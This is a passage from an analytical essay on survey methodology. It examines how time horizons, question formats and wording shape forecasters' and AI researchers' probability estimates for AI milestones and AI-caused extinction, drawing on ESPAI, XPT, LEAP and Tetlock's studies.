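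Neglecting time can also make forecasts more accurate when the first estimate is too high. If 40% was too high for three months, then 41% for six was a better forecast than the 64% that consistent reasoning would have produced. Tetlock and colleagues make this point about long-range forecasts, where failing to raise the later figures can offset an initial overestimate. An accurate figure for 2100 would therefore not show that the person who gave it had considered the date.

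The Assad result is starker than the other examples in the underlying research, which Mellers and colleagues published in 2015. In those examples, regular forecasters did raise their answers for the longer period, though by less than they should have. *Superforecasting* reports only four percentages for the Assad result, without the size of any group or the spread of its answers. The one-point difference between two groups could easily have been five points, or zero, if the groups had included different people. The nine-point rise among superforecasters is also uncertain.

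It is also unclear what the superforecasters did differently. None of them saw both versions of the question, and Tetlock and Gardner infer that they considered other periods unprompted. They may have learned this habit from the tournament, where forecasters found out within months how they had done, but forecasters can't practice this way on questions about 2100.

### Forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years

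Tetlock had also collected forecasts over much longer periods, from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. All were specialists or well-educated generalists, and this time each person answered for several periods. They estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for changes to national borders through secession, war or negotiation.

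The instructions helped the forecasters by explaining that cumulative risk "can never go down over time" and asking them to judge how quickly it rises. But the forecasters had only about a minute per country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points. Many of the events were unlikely, and 65% of all answers were zero.

Across 2,172 sets of three answers, the average forecast rose by four percentage points between 5 and 10 years and by another eight between 10 and 25. The second interval is three times as long as the first, so at a constant rate the second rise would have been nearly three times as large as the first, but it was only twice as large. Among people who gave a five-year probability of 10% or more, most of the later answers were lower than a constant rate would imply. Specialists in nuclear proliferation came closest to a constant rate, and they also made the most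 accurate forecasts about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons.

Some of the shortfall may come from the answer scale. A person who believed that a country had a 6% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power within five years had to round up to 10%. At a constant rate, 6% over five years becomes 27% over 25 years, but 10% becomes 41%. If this person answered 30% for 25 years, they would seem to have neglected the longer period, even though they had only rounded as instructed. Rounding down can have the opposite effect, but for rare events, more people's true beliefs probably lie just above 5% than just below 15%.

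A constant rate is also the wrong standard for some of the countries. One forecaster in 1997 wrote that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea was five to ten years away. For a country on the edge, answers of 50% within five years and 60% within 25 would be reasonable, although a constant rate would imply 97% within 25. These are transition risks, like the arrival of very capable AI, and most of the probability belongs in the early years. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that risk need not be constant but doubt that this explains their results. In their view, the years from 1997 to 2022 weren't a period of such changes, but the forecasters couldn't have known that in 1997.

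Nuclear war is closer to an ongoing risk, and the 1997 group gave probabilities of it happening within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The table compares the average answers with the probabilities expected if each group's ten-year risk continued at the same rate.

| Period | Proliferation experts | Their 10-year risk at a constant rate | Other forecasters | Their 10-year risk at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
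| 10 years | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The experts' average answers fit a constant rate very closely, even over a century. But there were only 11 experts, and the scale had steps of ten points, so an average of 5% could mean that about half answered 10% and the rest zero. The other forecasters gave higher probabilities for short periods but raised them much more slowly as the period lengthened, so the two groups gave almost the same probability for the longest period.

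The slower rise could occur without any individual making an error, because averaging people who believe in different constant rates also produces it. These forecasters disagreed sharply, and those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave much higher probabilities of war than those who thought it was robust. Some may also have expected the danger to fade as the Cold War receded. Even so, both groups gave higher probabilities for each longer period, more than tripling them between 10 and 100 years. People who see several periods together and are reminded that risk accumulates can evidently adjust their probabilities for the length of the period.

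### One date or several

Tetlock's long-range forecasters saw all the periods together, which psychologists call joint evaluation. The bird study and the Assad test used separate evaluation, in which each person sees one version. The choice between them can change answers a lot, as Kahneman and Jack Knetsch found in a telephone survey whose results Carson reproduces. People who heard only about better equipment and personnel for rescue work offered $123 on average. Other people first said what they would pay for environmental services in general, then how much of that should go to preparing for disasters, and finally how much of the disaster money should go to rescue equipment and personnel, which came to $14.

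Kahneman and colleagues give two reasons why quantities matter more in joint evaluation. People who see the quantity change learn that it is relevant, and they can compare each value with the others. Either 20,000 or 200,000 dead birds seems like a large number on its own, and only someone who sees both figures notices that one is ten times the other. Dates may be hard to judge in the same way, since 2050 and 2100 both sound far off unless people see them together.

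People also have social reasons to vary their answers. Being asked about three dates in a row suggests to them that the researcher expects three different numbers. Most people who see the dates together also realise that giving a lower figure for a later date would look foolish.

How answers rise is therefore more informative than the fact that they do. In experiments that varied both how bad something was and how much of it there was, Kahneman and colleagues found that people treated the amount as a separate consideration to add on. They seemed to reason, for example, that a medical procedure was painful but at least it was short. When people judged the decline of various animal species, a steeper decline raised their concern by about the same amount for popular and unpopular species. Logically, the size of the decline should be multiplied by the importance of the species, because losing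 half of a population matters more if the species matters more.

The formula for transition risk also requires multiplication. Suppose two people agree that superintelligence has a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and an 80% chance by 2100. One thinks its arrival would have a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the other thinks 50%. The first person's answers should go from 2% to 4%, and the second's from 20% to 40%. If both treat the later date as just one more reason to worry, each might add five points, giving 7% and 25%, which is too large an increase for the first person and too small for the second. If a survey published individual answers, researchers could check whether people with very different levels of worry raise their probabilities by similar factors or by similar numbers of points.

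Economists disagree about which kind of evaluation to trust more. Kahneman argued that researchers had long overlooked insensitivity to scope because they showed the same people several quantities. Carson thinks such comparisons are more informative than Kahneman allows. Kevin Boyle, who worked on the bird study with Desvousges and colleagues, pointed out in 2010 that separate evaluation is a stricter test than shopping, where people can compare alternatives before they choose. Many economists have since moved to surveys that show people several options, and people tend to be more sensitive to scope in these surveys. However, Boyle also cites evidence that such surveys may overstate what people would actually pay.

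For stated probabilities, joint evaluation is the better guide to a person's considered view of how risk grows over time. But public estimates usually come from people who answered a single question with one date or none, and separate evaluation shows how much attention people pay to a date when they answer that way.

Separate evaluation also needs many more respondents, because chance differences between the groups can hide the effect of the date. Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which is modest for a subject where some people say 1% and others 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point rise, like the superforecasters' in the Assad test, researchers would need almost 80 people for each date. For a rise from 5% to 7%, they would need nearly 1,600 for each date. Joint evaluation can use a much smaller group because it compares each person's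 answers with each other.

Researchers can collect both separate and joint evaluations with one questionnaire. In a design that Carson describes, one group values three goods in turn, a second group starts with the second good, and a third group values only the last. Each group's first answers, which people give before seeing any alternative, serve as separate evaluations, and the full sets of answers from the first two groups serve as joint ones. A survey on AI risk could ask everyone about every date. A third of the respondents could see 2030 first, a third 2050 and a third 2100, each on its own page, before they all went on to the remaining dates. If the first answers were similar across the three groups but the full sets rose with later dates, this would show that respondents believe the date matters but don't take it into account until they see another one.

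## Asking for a year instead of a probability

In randomised experiments within ESPAI, AI researchers gave much later forecasts when asked for the probability of a milestone by a given date than when asked for the date at which it reaches a given probability. The choice of question shouldn't matter, because both answers express the same belief. For example, a researcher who thinks machines have an even chance of outperforming people by 2050 should answer "50%" if asked how likely this is by 2050, and "2050" if asked when it becomes 50% likely.

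Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of two formats for the whole questionnaire. In the fixed-years format, respondents give the probability that AI will reach a milestone by each of three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In the fixed-probabilities format, they give the number of years until the probability of reaching it is 10%, 50% and 90%. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), or machines that outperform people at every task, AI Impacts (2022) asked one group "How likely is it that HLMI exists" in 10, 20 and 40 years. The team used 40 years instead of 50 to keep the results comparable with the first survey, which used 40 by mistake.

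The table shows the median answers about HLMI from two rounds. The 2016 figures come from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), and the 2023 figures come from a reanalysis by Tom Adamczewski, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024).

| Survey | Years until HLMI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely | Probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years |
|---|---|---|
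| 2016 | 15, 40, 100 | 1%, 10%, 30% |
| 2023 | 5, 20, 50 | 10%, 30%, 50% |

In 2023, people asked when HLMI would be 50% likely typically answered 20 years. People asked how likely it was within 20 years typically answered 30%, and their answers typically didn't reach 50% until 40 years. Grace and colleagues found the same two-to-one ratio after fitting curves to the answers, with the 50% point 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities format and 34 years away in the fixed-years format. The 2022 survey found a difference in the same direction. The 17-year gap between formats is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast for HLMI moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, a period of rapid progress that included the release of ChatGPT.

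The effect also appears among non-specialists and in forecasts of things other than HLMI. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, gave later forecasts when questions named the dates.

A separate team found the effect again in 2019. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, analysed forecasts from 289 researchers and reported that the fixed-probabilities format made the expected wait for human-level AI 57% shorter. But their results table gives a coefficient of −0.57 on a logarithmic scale, which means the wait was about 57% as long, or 43% shorter. They ask anyone who cites the result to mention that it would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of variables tested.

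Researchers do take dates into account. In the fixed-years format in 2023, the median probability rose from 10% within 10 years to 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. That is faster than a constant hazard rate would imply, since 10% within 10 years would become only 19% within 20 and 34% within 40. These respondents saw all three dates together, which makes them less likely to give the same probability for each. Even so, 206 of about 2,750 participants gave at least one set of probabilities that fell as the period lengthened, and Grace and colleagues removed those answers.

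### From three answers to one curve

To combine the two formats, the ESPAI team fits a curve called a gamma distribution to each person's three answers, showing how the probability rises over time. Two numbers set the curve's shape and how far it stretches along the time axis, and the team uses the values that bring the curve as close as possible to the three answers. The team then averages everyone's probabilities for each future year. The headline forecast is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

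For HLMI, that year was 2047, which combines two groups' separate forecasts of about 2040 and 2057. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018) said they averaged answers from the two question formats because earlier research did not clearly show which was more accurate.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's answers. Adamczewski found that more than 15% of the fitted curves matched the answers very badly, often because they were close to two answers but far from the third. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used flexible curves that match all three answers exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

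Whether Adamczewski combined the curves by their mean or their median made more difference. The median gives lower probabilities for early years and higher ones for late years, so it puts more of the probability on arrival in between. He prefers the median but has little confidence that it is the better choice.

Another limitation of gamma curves, as Zhang and colleagues point out, is that they always approach 100%, so they can't represent someone who thinks human-level AI might never arrive. ESPAI's curves are therefore of little use for judging whether a person's answers for 2100 and "ever" are consistent.

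### Why naming a date might lead to later forecasts

People may hesitate to attach a high probability to a particular date. Stating a 90% chance within 20 years may feel bolder than answering "20 years" when the form already supplies the 90%. Answers about truck driving in the 2016 survey fit this explanation. Both formats produced a 50% chance of automation within ten years, but people asked when automation would be 90% likely gave a median of 20 years, while those asked how likely it was within 20 years gave a median of only 75%.

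But this hesitation can't be a general reluctance to give high numbers. In the 2023 survey, the median probability given for automating retail sales within 50 years was 90%, and more than a quarter of respondents answered 100%.

The time periods listed in the question may also influence the answers. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 50 years might assume that they cover the plausible range, then give a low probability for the first and a high one for the last. If so, 10 years should get a higher probability when it is the longest option than when it is the shortest.

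Zhang and colleagues published results that allow a rough check. For a set of narrower milestones, the 2016 survey asked some respondents about 10, 20 and 50 years, while the 2019 survey asked about 1, 5 and 10. Other respondents answered in the fixed-probabilities format, which was the same in both surveys. The table gives median answers for three of the milestones.

| Milestone | Probability within 10 years, 2016 | Probability within 10 years, 2019 | Years until 50% likely, 2016 | Years until 50% likely, 2019 |
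|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a good history essay | 25% | 85% | 7 | 10 |
| Fold laundry | 55% | 80% | 5.5 | 10 |
| Recognise an object from a single example | 25% | 60% | 8 | 10 |

The change in the dates offered explains the large rise in the ten-year probabilities better than AI progress between the two surveys does. People who answered in the other format expected a longer wait for these milestones in 2019 than in 2016. The 2019 wording was also more demanding, because it required someone to achieve the milestone publicly, not just that it be feasible, as in 2016.

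With the shorter range of dates, the usual difference between formats could reverse. In 2019, the median fixed-years respondent gave both the essay and laundry tasks a 50% chance within five years, while the median date in the format that asked for a year was ten years away.

This evidence is suggestive at best, because each median in the table comes from only 14 to 22 people, the comparison between surveys isn't randomised, and most milestones moved earlier in both formats. But research on other subjects also suggests that the options in a question affect the answers. *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations*, a study of American households, found that people's inflation forecasts depended on the design of the question, and linked part of the difference to priming by the ranges offered.

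The fixed-probabilities format may have its own bias, towards early dates. Asking how many years it will take until HLMI is 90% likely suggests that it will become 90% likely. Respondents could write "never", which ESPAI recorded as 100 million years, but the average answer for HLMI is too low for even 1 in 200 to have done so. The rest may have been confident that HLMI would arrive, or the question may have discouraged them from considering that it might not.

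Experiments outside AI don't settle which format is better. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the ruble. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first survey and in the last was 0.58 when the questions gave probabilities and asked for values, and 0.26 when they gave values and asked for probabilities. Asking for values is therefore better for identifying skilled forecasters, but the forecasts it produces are not necessarily more accurate. Some participants also misunderstood this format and gave answers in an impossible order. An earlier paper, *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, found that asking for probabilities was slightly but consistently more accurate, and that most participants preferred it.

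### Two forecasts for nearly the same event

ESPAI also asks about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, but in the combined 2023 forecast it came 69 years later.

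| Milestone, 2023 survey | 10% likely by | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (all tasks) | 2027 | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL (all occupations) | 2037 | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |

Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts differ so much, but the questions differ in more than their definitions. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents consider when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This exercise may remind them of obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't.

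The FAOL curve also describes individual views poorly. Adamczewski found that many respondents' curves gave a probability close to zero for 2080 and 2100, while many others gave one close to 100%. He suggests treating the HLMI and FAOL questions as versions of one question and combining the answers. With his other changes, this gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Of the seven academic articles he checked that quoted either forecast, six gave only the earlier HLMI forecast.

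The choice between HLMI and FAOL affects the test of whether a person's probability of catastrophe grows in step with their probability of arrival. Interpolating between the dates in the table, the probability of HLMI rises from just over 50% by 2050 to just under 80% by 2100, so a person with those beliefs should raise their probability of catastrophe by about half. The probability of FAOL rises from about 20% to about 45%, so a person with those beliefs should more than double it. A rise in the probability of catastrophe from 4% by 2050 to 6% by 2100 would therefore look sensible when compared with HLMI but too small when compared with FAOL.

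Both curves describe what researchers believed in October 2023. Their forecast for FAOL was 48 years earlier than the one from summer 2022, and opinions may have changed again since. The curves are a reasonable standard for judging the same survey's answers about catastrophe, but not for judging estimates from 2026.

### Arrival dates in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel provides more recent forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In April and May 2026, the panel estimated the chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that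 AGI exists. It then forecast the year in which they would agree, assuming that they would do so before 2100.

The median expert gave it an 80% chance of happening. Assuming it happens, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these figures by 80% gives the overall probability by each date.

| Date | Probability if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall probability |
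|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' overall probability of AGI therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s, later than the median year of 2050. The conversion is approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

By the same test, someone who holds these beliefs and fears only AGI should consider catastrophe twice as likely by 2050 as by 2039, and twice as likely by 2100 as by 2050.

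Superforecasters on the panel also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047. In the XPT four years earlier, superforecasters gave probabilities that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by fixed years. Their median answers were 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The two projects used different definitions and formats, but superforecasters now seem to expect AGI sooner without seeming much more certain that it will arrive this century.

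### The same method applied to harm

ESPAI's experiment covered only AI's abilities, and ESPAI never asked for a year in its questions about extinction. In 2026, LEAP used a similar two-step method for harm. In the first step, the experts gave a median chance of 62% that an AI-driven event would cause 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute then asked them to assume that such an event would happen and say when. The median expert gave a one-in-four chance by 2031 and an even chance by 2035.

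The overall probability is therefore about 15% by 2031 (a quarter of 62%) and 31% by 2035 (half of 62%). Superforecasters gave the event a 70% chance and the same dates, so their overall probabilities are about 17% and 35%.

| | By 2031 | By 2035 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' answers, converted | 15% | 31% | 62% |
| Constant hazard rate of 3.9% a year | 20% | 31% | 62% |

The experts' answers are close to what an ongoing risk of about 4% a year would produce, although they imply somewhat less danger in the first five years. They don't fit the idea that the danger begins with AGI, since experts gave AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. It makes sense that harm on this scale could come before AGI, because the forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and neither requires a system that can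 outperform professionals at nearly everything.

The survey did not ask these experts directly how likely the event is by 2031. If naming a date has the same effect here as it does for HLMI, their answer would have been lower than 15%. The survey did ask for probabilities by 2030, 2050 and 2100 for catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity.

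## AI researchers asked about "ever" and "within 100 years"

In 2023, AI Impacts asked some AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something comparable, without giving a time limit. It asked others how likely this is within the next 100 years. Both groups gave a median answer of 5%. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random and nobody saw both, which makes this the most direct test of separate evaluation for a question about extinction from AI. Although the medians were equal, other figures from the same experiment suggest that the time limit made a small difference. Many coherent beliefs about when AI will arrive would also produce a small difference.

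### Three versions of one question

For ESPAI's 2023 round, AI Impacts listed about 21,800 researchers who had published the year before in the journal JMLR or at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI). It found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of these addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. The invitation offered $50 and described the subject only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with strong views about risk.

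Grace and colleagues compared samples of people who did and didn't reply, and found that women, highly cited researchers and people working in industry were less likely to take part. This could bias the answers overall, but it shouldn't create a difference between versions of a question, because each person received a version at random.

The extinction question came at the end of the questionnaire, which 95% of participants reached. Every version of the question began "What probability do you put on" and described the outcome as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differed in the cause they named and whether they gave a time period.

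| Cause | Horizon | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

The 100-year version was new in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the horizons can be compared in only one survey round. The other two versions had also appeared in 2022, when about 150 people answered each and the medians were the same as in 2023.

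Grace and colleagues describe the last column in one place as the share who gave more than 10%, and in another as the share who gave 10% or more. The second description must be right, because if 51% of people had given more than 10% in the version about control, its median would have been above 10%.

### Equal medians, unequal answers

The share of people who gave at least 10% was six percentage points lower for the 100-year version than for the undated one. Whether chance could explain this depends on the standard error of the gap, which measures how far it would typically stray from its true value because of who happened to land in each group:

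√(0.47 × 0.53 ÷ 1,321 + 0.41 × 0.59 ÷ 655) ≈ 0.024

The standard error is therefore 2.4 points, and the gap is two and a half times as large. If the date had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up in about one in a hundred experiments. The true gap is probably between 1 and 11 points.

The means give weaker evidence. They differ by 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.1, and chance would produce a difference that large about once in ten experiments. The means are imprecise because individual answers vary so much, with a standard deviation of about 23 points in the undated version. Taken alone, they are consistent with the date having no effect. But Grace and colleagues didn't pick the 10% cut-off to bring out a difference between the two versions, since they report the same cut-off for an older question and for the previous round. On balance, the researchers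 probably gave slightly lower answers for 100 years.

The six-point gap could arise even if the date changed few people's answers by much. Someone who would say 10% for all time and 8% for the next century crosses the cut-off by dropping two points.

The medians don't show the shift because so many people answer in round numbers. If hardly anyone gives a figure between 5% and 10%, the median will be 5% whenever more than half of the group gives at least 5% and less than half gives at least 10%. The shares giving at least 10% were 47% and 41%, both below half, so both medians are 5%. Even if the share had fallen to 20%, the median might have stayed the same.

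This has happened before in the same survey. All participants also estimate the probability that HLMI (machines that outperform people at every task) will have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean answer fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% in both years and in 2016.

The date probably mattered most, in proportion, to people who thought the risk was low, which would make sense if many of them doubt that dangerous AI will arrive within 100 years. Grace and colleagues report an interquartile range (the gap between the answers a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the ranking) of 19 points for the undated version and 19.9 points for the 100-year version. People seldom use tenths of a percent unless their answer is tiny, so the middle half of the answers most likely ran from 1%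 to 20% in the undated version and from 0.1% to 20% in the other.

### How much lower the 100-year answers should have been

If advanced AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, a careful respondent's "within 100 years" answer divided by their "ever" answer should equal the chance that it arrives within 100 years divided by the chance that it ever arrives.

For people answering in October 2023, the 100-year period ended in 2123. ESPAI's combined forecast gave HLMI an 80% chance by 2110, so just over 80% by 2123. The forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL), which asks about occupations instead of tasks, gave a 50% chance by 2116. Both fitted curves eventually approach 100%. If a group's estimated risk of catastrophe rose in proportion to the HLMI curve, its average answer for 100 years should therefore be a little over four-fifths of its average for all time. The fraction should be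 about half if the risk followed the FAOL curve instead.

| What respondents did | 100-year mean as a share of the undated mean | Expected 100-year mean |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone ignored the date | 100% | 16% |
| Everyone followed the HLMI curve | 82% | 13% |
| Two-thirds ignored the date and one-third followed the FAOL curve | 84% | 14% |
| Everyone followed the FAOL curve | 51% | 8% |
| Actual answers | 89% | 14.4% |

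With these sample sizes, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 102%. That range rules out the FAOL curve as a description of the whole group, but none of the other rows. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about three points between the means. If respondents followed the HLMI curve, the gap would be almost exactly that size, so even a group that took full account of the date would have had a fair chance of appearing to ignore it.

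The row with mixed behavior makes a simple conclusion hardest to draw. Most people in that group give the same answer whatever the date and the rest halve theirs, yet their combined average is almost the same as when everyone reasons well from an early forecast.

The mean also gives more weight to the most worried people, because an answer of 80% adds 16 times as much to it as an answer of 5%. If the most worried researchers also expect AI soonest, their answers should hardly change between the two versions, and the group's mean will change less than its average forecast of arrival implies. The results by region are weak evidence of such a link between worry and early forecasts. Researchers who did their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest and gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who did theirs in Europe or North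 America.

Some people may also have assumed that the undated question covered a period shorter than 100 years, since many had earlier answered questions about AI in 2028 or 2043, or about how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. For them, adding "within the next 100 years" would lengthen the period and should raise their answers. If others took the undated question literally, the date should lower their answers, and the two effects would partly cancel out in the average.

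### What the public data can and can't settle

The surest way to tell bias from an expectation of early danger would be to compare both answers from the same person, alongside that person's forecast of when AI will arrive. ESPAI doesn't allow this comparison, because no participant answered more than one version of the extinction question. But AI Impacts has published the anonymised responses, and *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, introduces Tom Adamczewski's open-source code for analysing them. An analyst could link each participant's answers across the questionnaire and approximate the comparison fairly closely in two ways.

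The first test is to group people by when they expect AI to automate all work, then compare answers to the two versions of the question within each group. People who are nearly certain this will happen before 2123 should give about the same answers to both versions, while people who expect it much later should give far lower answers to the 100-year version. If the gap between versions is equally small in both groups, the people who expect it later are neglecting the date.

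The FAOL forecasts suit this test well because Adamczewski found that many individual curves are close to zero at 2100 and many others are close to 100%. AI Impacts assigned the questions independently, so about 180 people should have given both a usable FAOL forecast and an answer to the 100-year version, and about 370 should have given a usable forecast and an answer to the undated version. If half of each group expects late arrival, the comparison for that half would involve roughly 90 and 180 people, enough to detect a gap of about eight points in the means. People who put most of the chance of automation after 2123 could well show a gap that large, if their undated answers are about as high as everyone else's.

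The test is less reliable for participants who gave probabilities for fixed dates. They answered for at most 50 years ahead, so the chance they give to automation arriving by 2123 depends on the curve the analyst fits to their answers. Participants who named the year in which automation becomes 90% likely are easier to classify. Also, someone who thinks AI could destroy humanity long before it can do every job has no reason to tie the two forecasts together.

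The second approach uses the question about "extremely bad" long-run effects, which had no end date and which everyone answered earlier in the questionnaire. An analyst could use each person's answer as a baseline, calculate how far their extinction answer was from it, and check whether the gap was smaller for those who saw "within the next 100 years". This would remove much of the noise caused by differences in how worried people are overall. The earlier question could also have made answers to the two versions more alike, since someone who had written 5% for extremely bad effects might repeat it for extinction, whichever version they saw.

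### The effect of mentioning loss of control

The third version had no date either, but it asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Its median was 10%, twice that of the other versions. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause such an outcome (deliberate misuse is another), so the probability for this version can't be higher than the probability for the general one. Psychologists call the error of rating a specific case as more likely than the general one the conjunction fallacy. People tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, even though each added detail makes the story less likely.

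The means show the same error. The version about control had a mean 3.2 points higher than the general undated version, a difference that chance alone would produce in fewer than 1 in 100 experiments. In 2022 the difference was 4.8 points in the same direction, although the samples were small. Naming a cause raised the average answer more than removing the 100-year limit did, even though it should have left the answer the same or lowered it.

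However, the doubling of the median exaggerates the effect of the wording about the cause. The share of people who gave at least 10% was 47% for the general version and 51% for the version about control. This four-point rise took the share past one half, so the median rose from 5% to 10%. The horizon changed the share by six points, but the share stayed below one half, so the median didn't move. Measured by the share of people giving at least 10%, the horizon had a slightly larger effect than the wording about the cause.

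The format of the question seems to affect answers more than the time horizon does. When participants estimated the chance of "extremely bad" effects, they divided 100% among five outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, and their mean for the worst was 9%. Later in the questionnaire, a nearly identical group gave extinction or disempowerment an average of about 17% across the three versions. The first question assumes that HLMI will exist, and "extremely bad" covers at least as much as extinction, so its answers should if anything be higher. Participants might have had less capable AI in mind when they answered the second question, or thought of disempowerment as bad but not extremely bad. Even so, the eight-point difference between the two formats is much larger than the 1.8-point effect of the horizon.

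Who answers can matter even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked people attending an event at Harvard an adapted form of the undated question. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5%, and the median was in the 40–60% range. The organisers had added the condition that AI development goes unimpeded and provided answer ranges, and the audience had chosen to attend. Because the question gave no date, the answers don't show whether the audience expected a catastrophe in ten years or in two hundred.

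### AI Impacts' case for combining the versions

According to AI Impacts, nearly everyone who reached the extinction question in the 2023 survey answered the version they saw. It was replying to readers who had concluded that most participants skipped the subject, because only about a quarter had answered the version about the next 100 years. AI Impacts also said the versions can be combined. Anyone who gives a 5% chance for the next century must give at least 5% for all time, and a 5% chance from loss of control likewise implies at least 5% from AI in general. AI Impacts therefore concludes that the median researcher gives at least a 5% chance to extinction or something similar, with no limit on when it happens.

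This is a sound lower bound because if each person's probability for all time is at least as high as their probability for 100 years, the group's median for all time must also be at least as high as its median for 100 years. Random assignment means the 655 people who answered the 100-year version can represent the other respondents.

A 5% chance of catastrophe by 2123 implies at least a 5% chance over all time, but not the reverse. A headline about the next century therefore shouldn't use the combined figure for more than 2,600 people. The evidence for that period comes from the 655 people who answered the 100-year version, which is still a large sample for a survey of specialists.

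The argument also assumes that people's beliefs are consistent, and the answers about loss of control cast doubt on this. By the same reasoning, the median of 10% for loss of control implies at least 10% for AI advances in general, yet the people who answered the general question gave a median of 5%. AI Impacts avoids the contradiction by claiming only "at least 5%", which the answers to all the versions support.

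AI Impacts counts the similar answers as a sign that the result is robust. That inference works for changes of wording that shouldn't matter, but a change of horizon should matter to anyone who thinks dangerous AI might arrive after 2123. If such people give the same answer to both questions, that is a reason for suspicion. The similarity of the two medians is reassuring only if most researchers expect the danger within a century. The HLMI forecast suggests that they do, but the FAOL forecast from the same survey gives only about a 50% chance of full automation by then.

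### Waiting for the 2024 results

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. The new round reuses almost all of the earlier questions, so it may include a second test of the 100-year version. A repeat on the same scale would show whether the six-point gap was a fluke. In October 2025 the group wrote that the results were "coming soon", but its blog had no newer post by mid-April 2026. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a betting market on the median answer in the next survey, was also unresolved in March 2026, when its creator promised to extend the deadline until the results came out.

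Researchers' opinions may have changed a good deal since the 2023 survey, in which 35% of those who answered a question about the pace of AI said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a newer survey in which more than half of the participating AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The two questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain. A researcher who now expects HLMI in the 2030s should also give more similar probabilities for "within 100 years" and "ever" than in 2023, which would make it even harder to tell from these two questions whether respondents ignore the time period.

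## Panels asked about 2030, 2050 and 2100 together

In the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, each participant gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 3,800 times higher for 2100 than for 2030, although the period was only about ten times as long. The AI experts' median was 150 times higher. These increases show that participants took the date into account. But seeing the three dates together encourages people to give higher probabilities for later ones, so the useful evidence is between which dates the probabilities rise and by how much.

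### How the tournament worked

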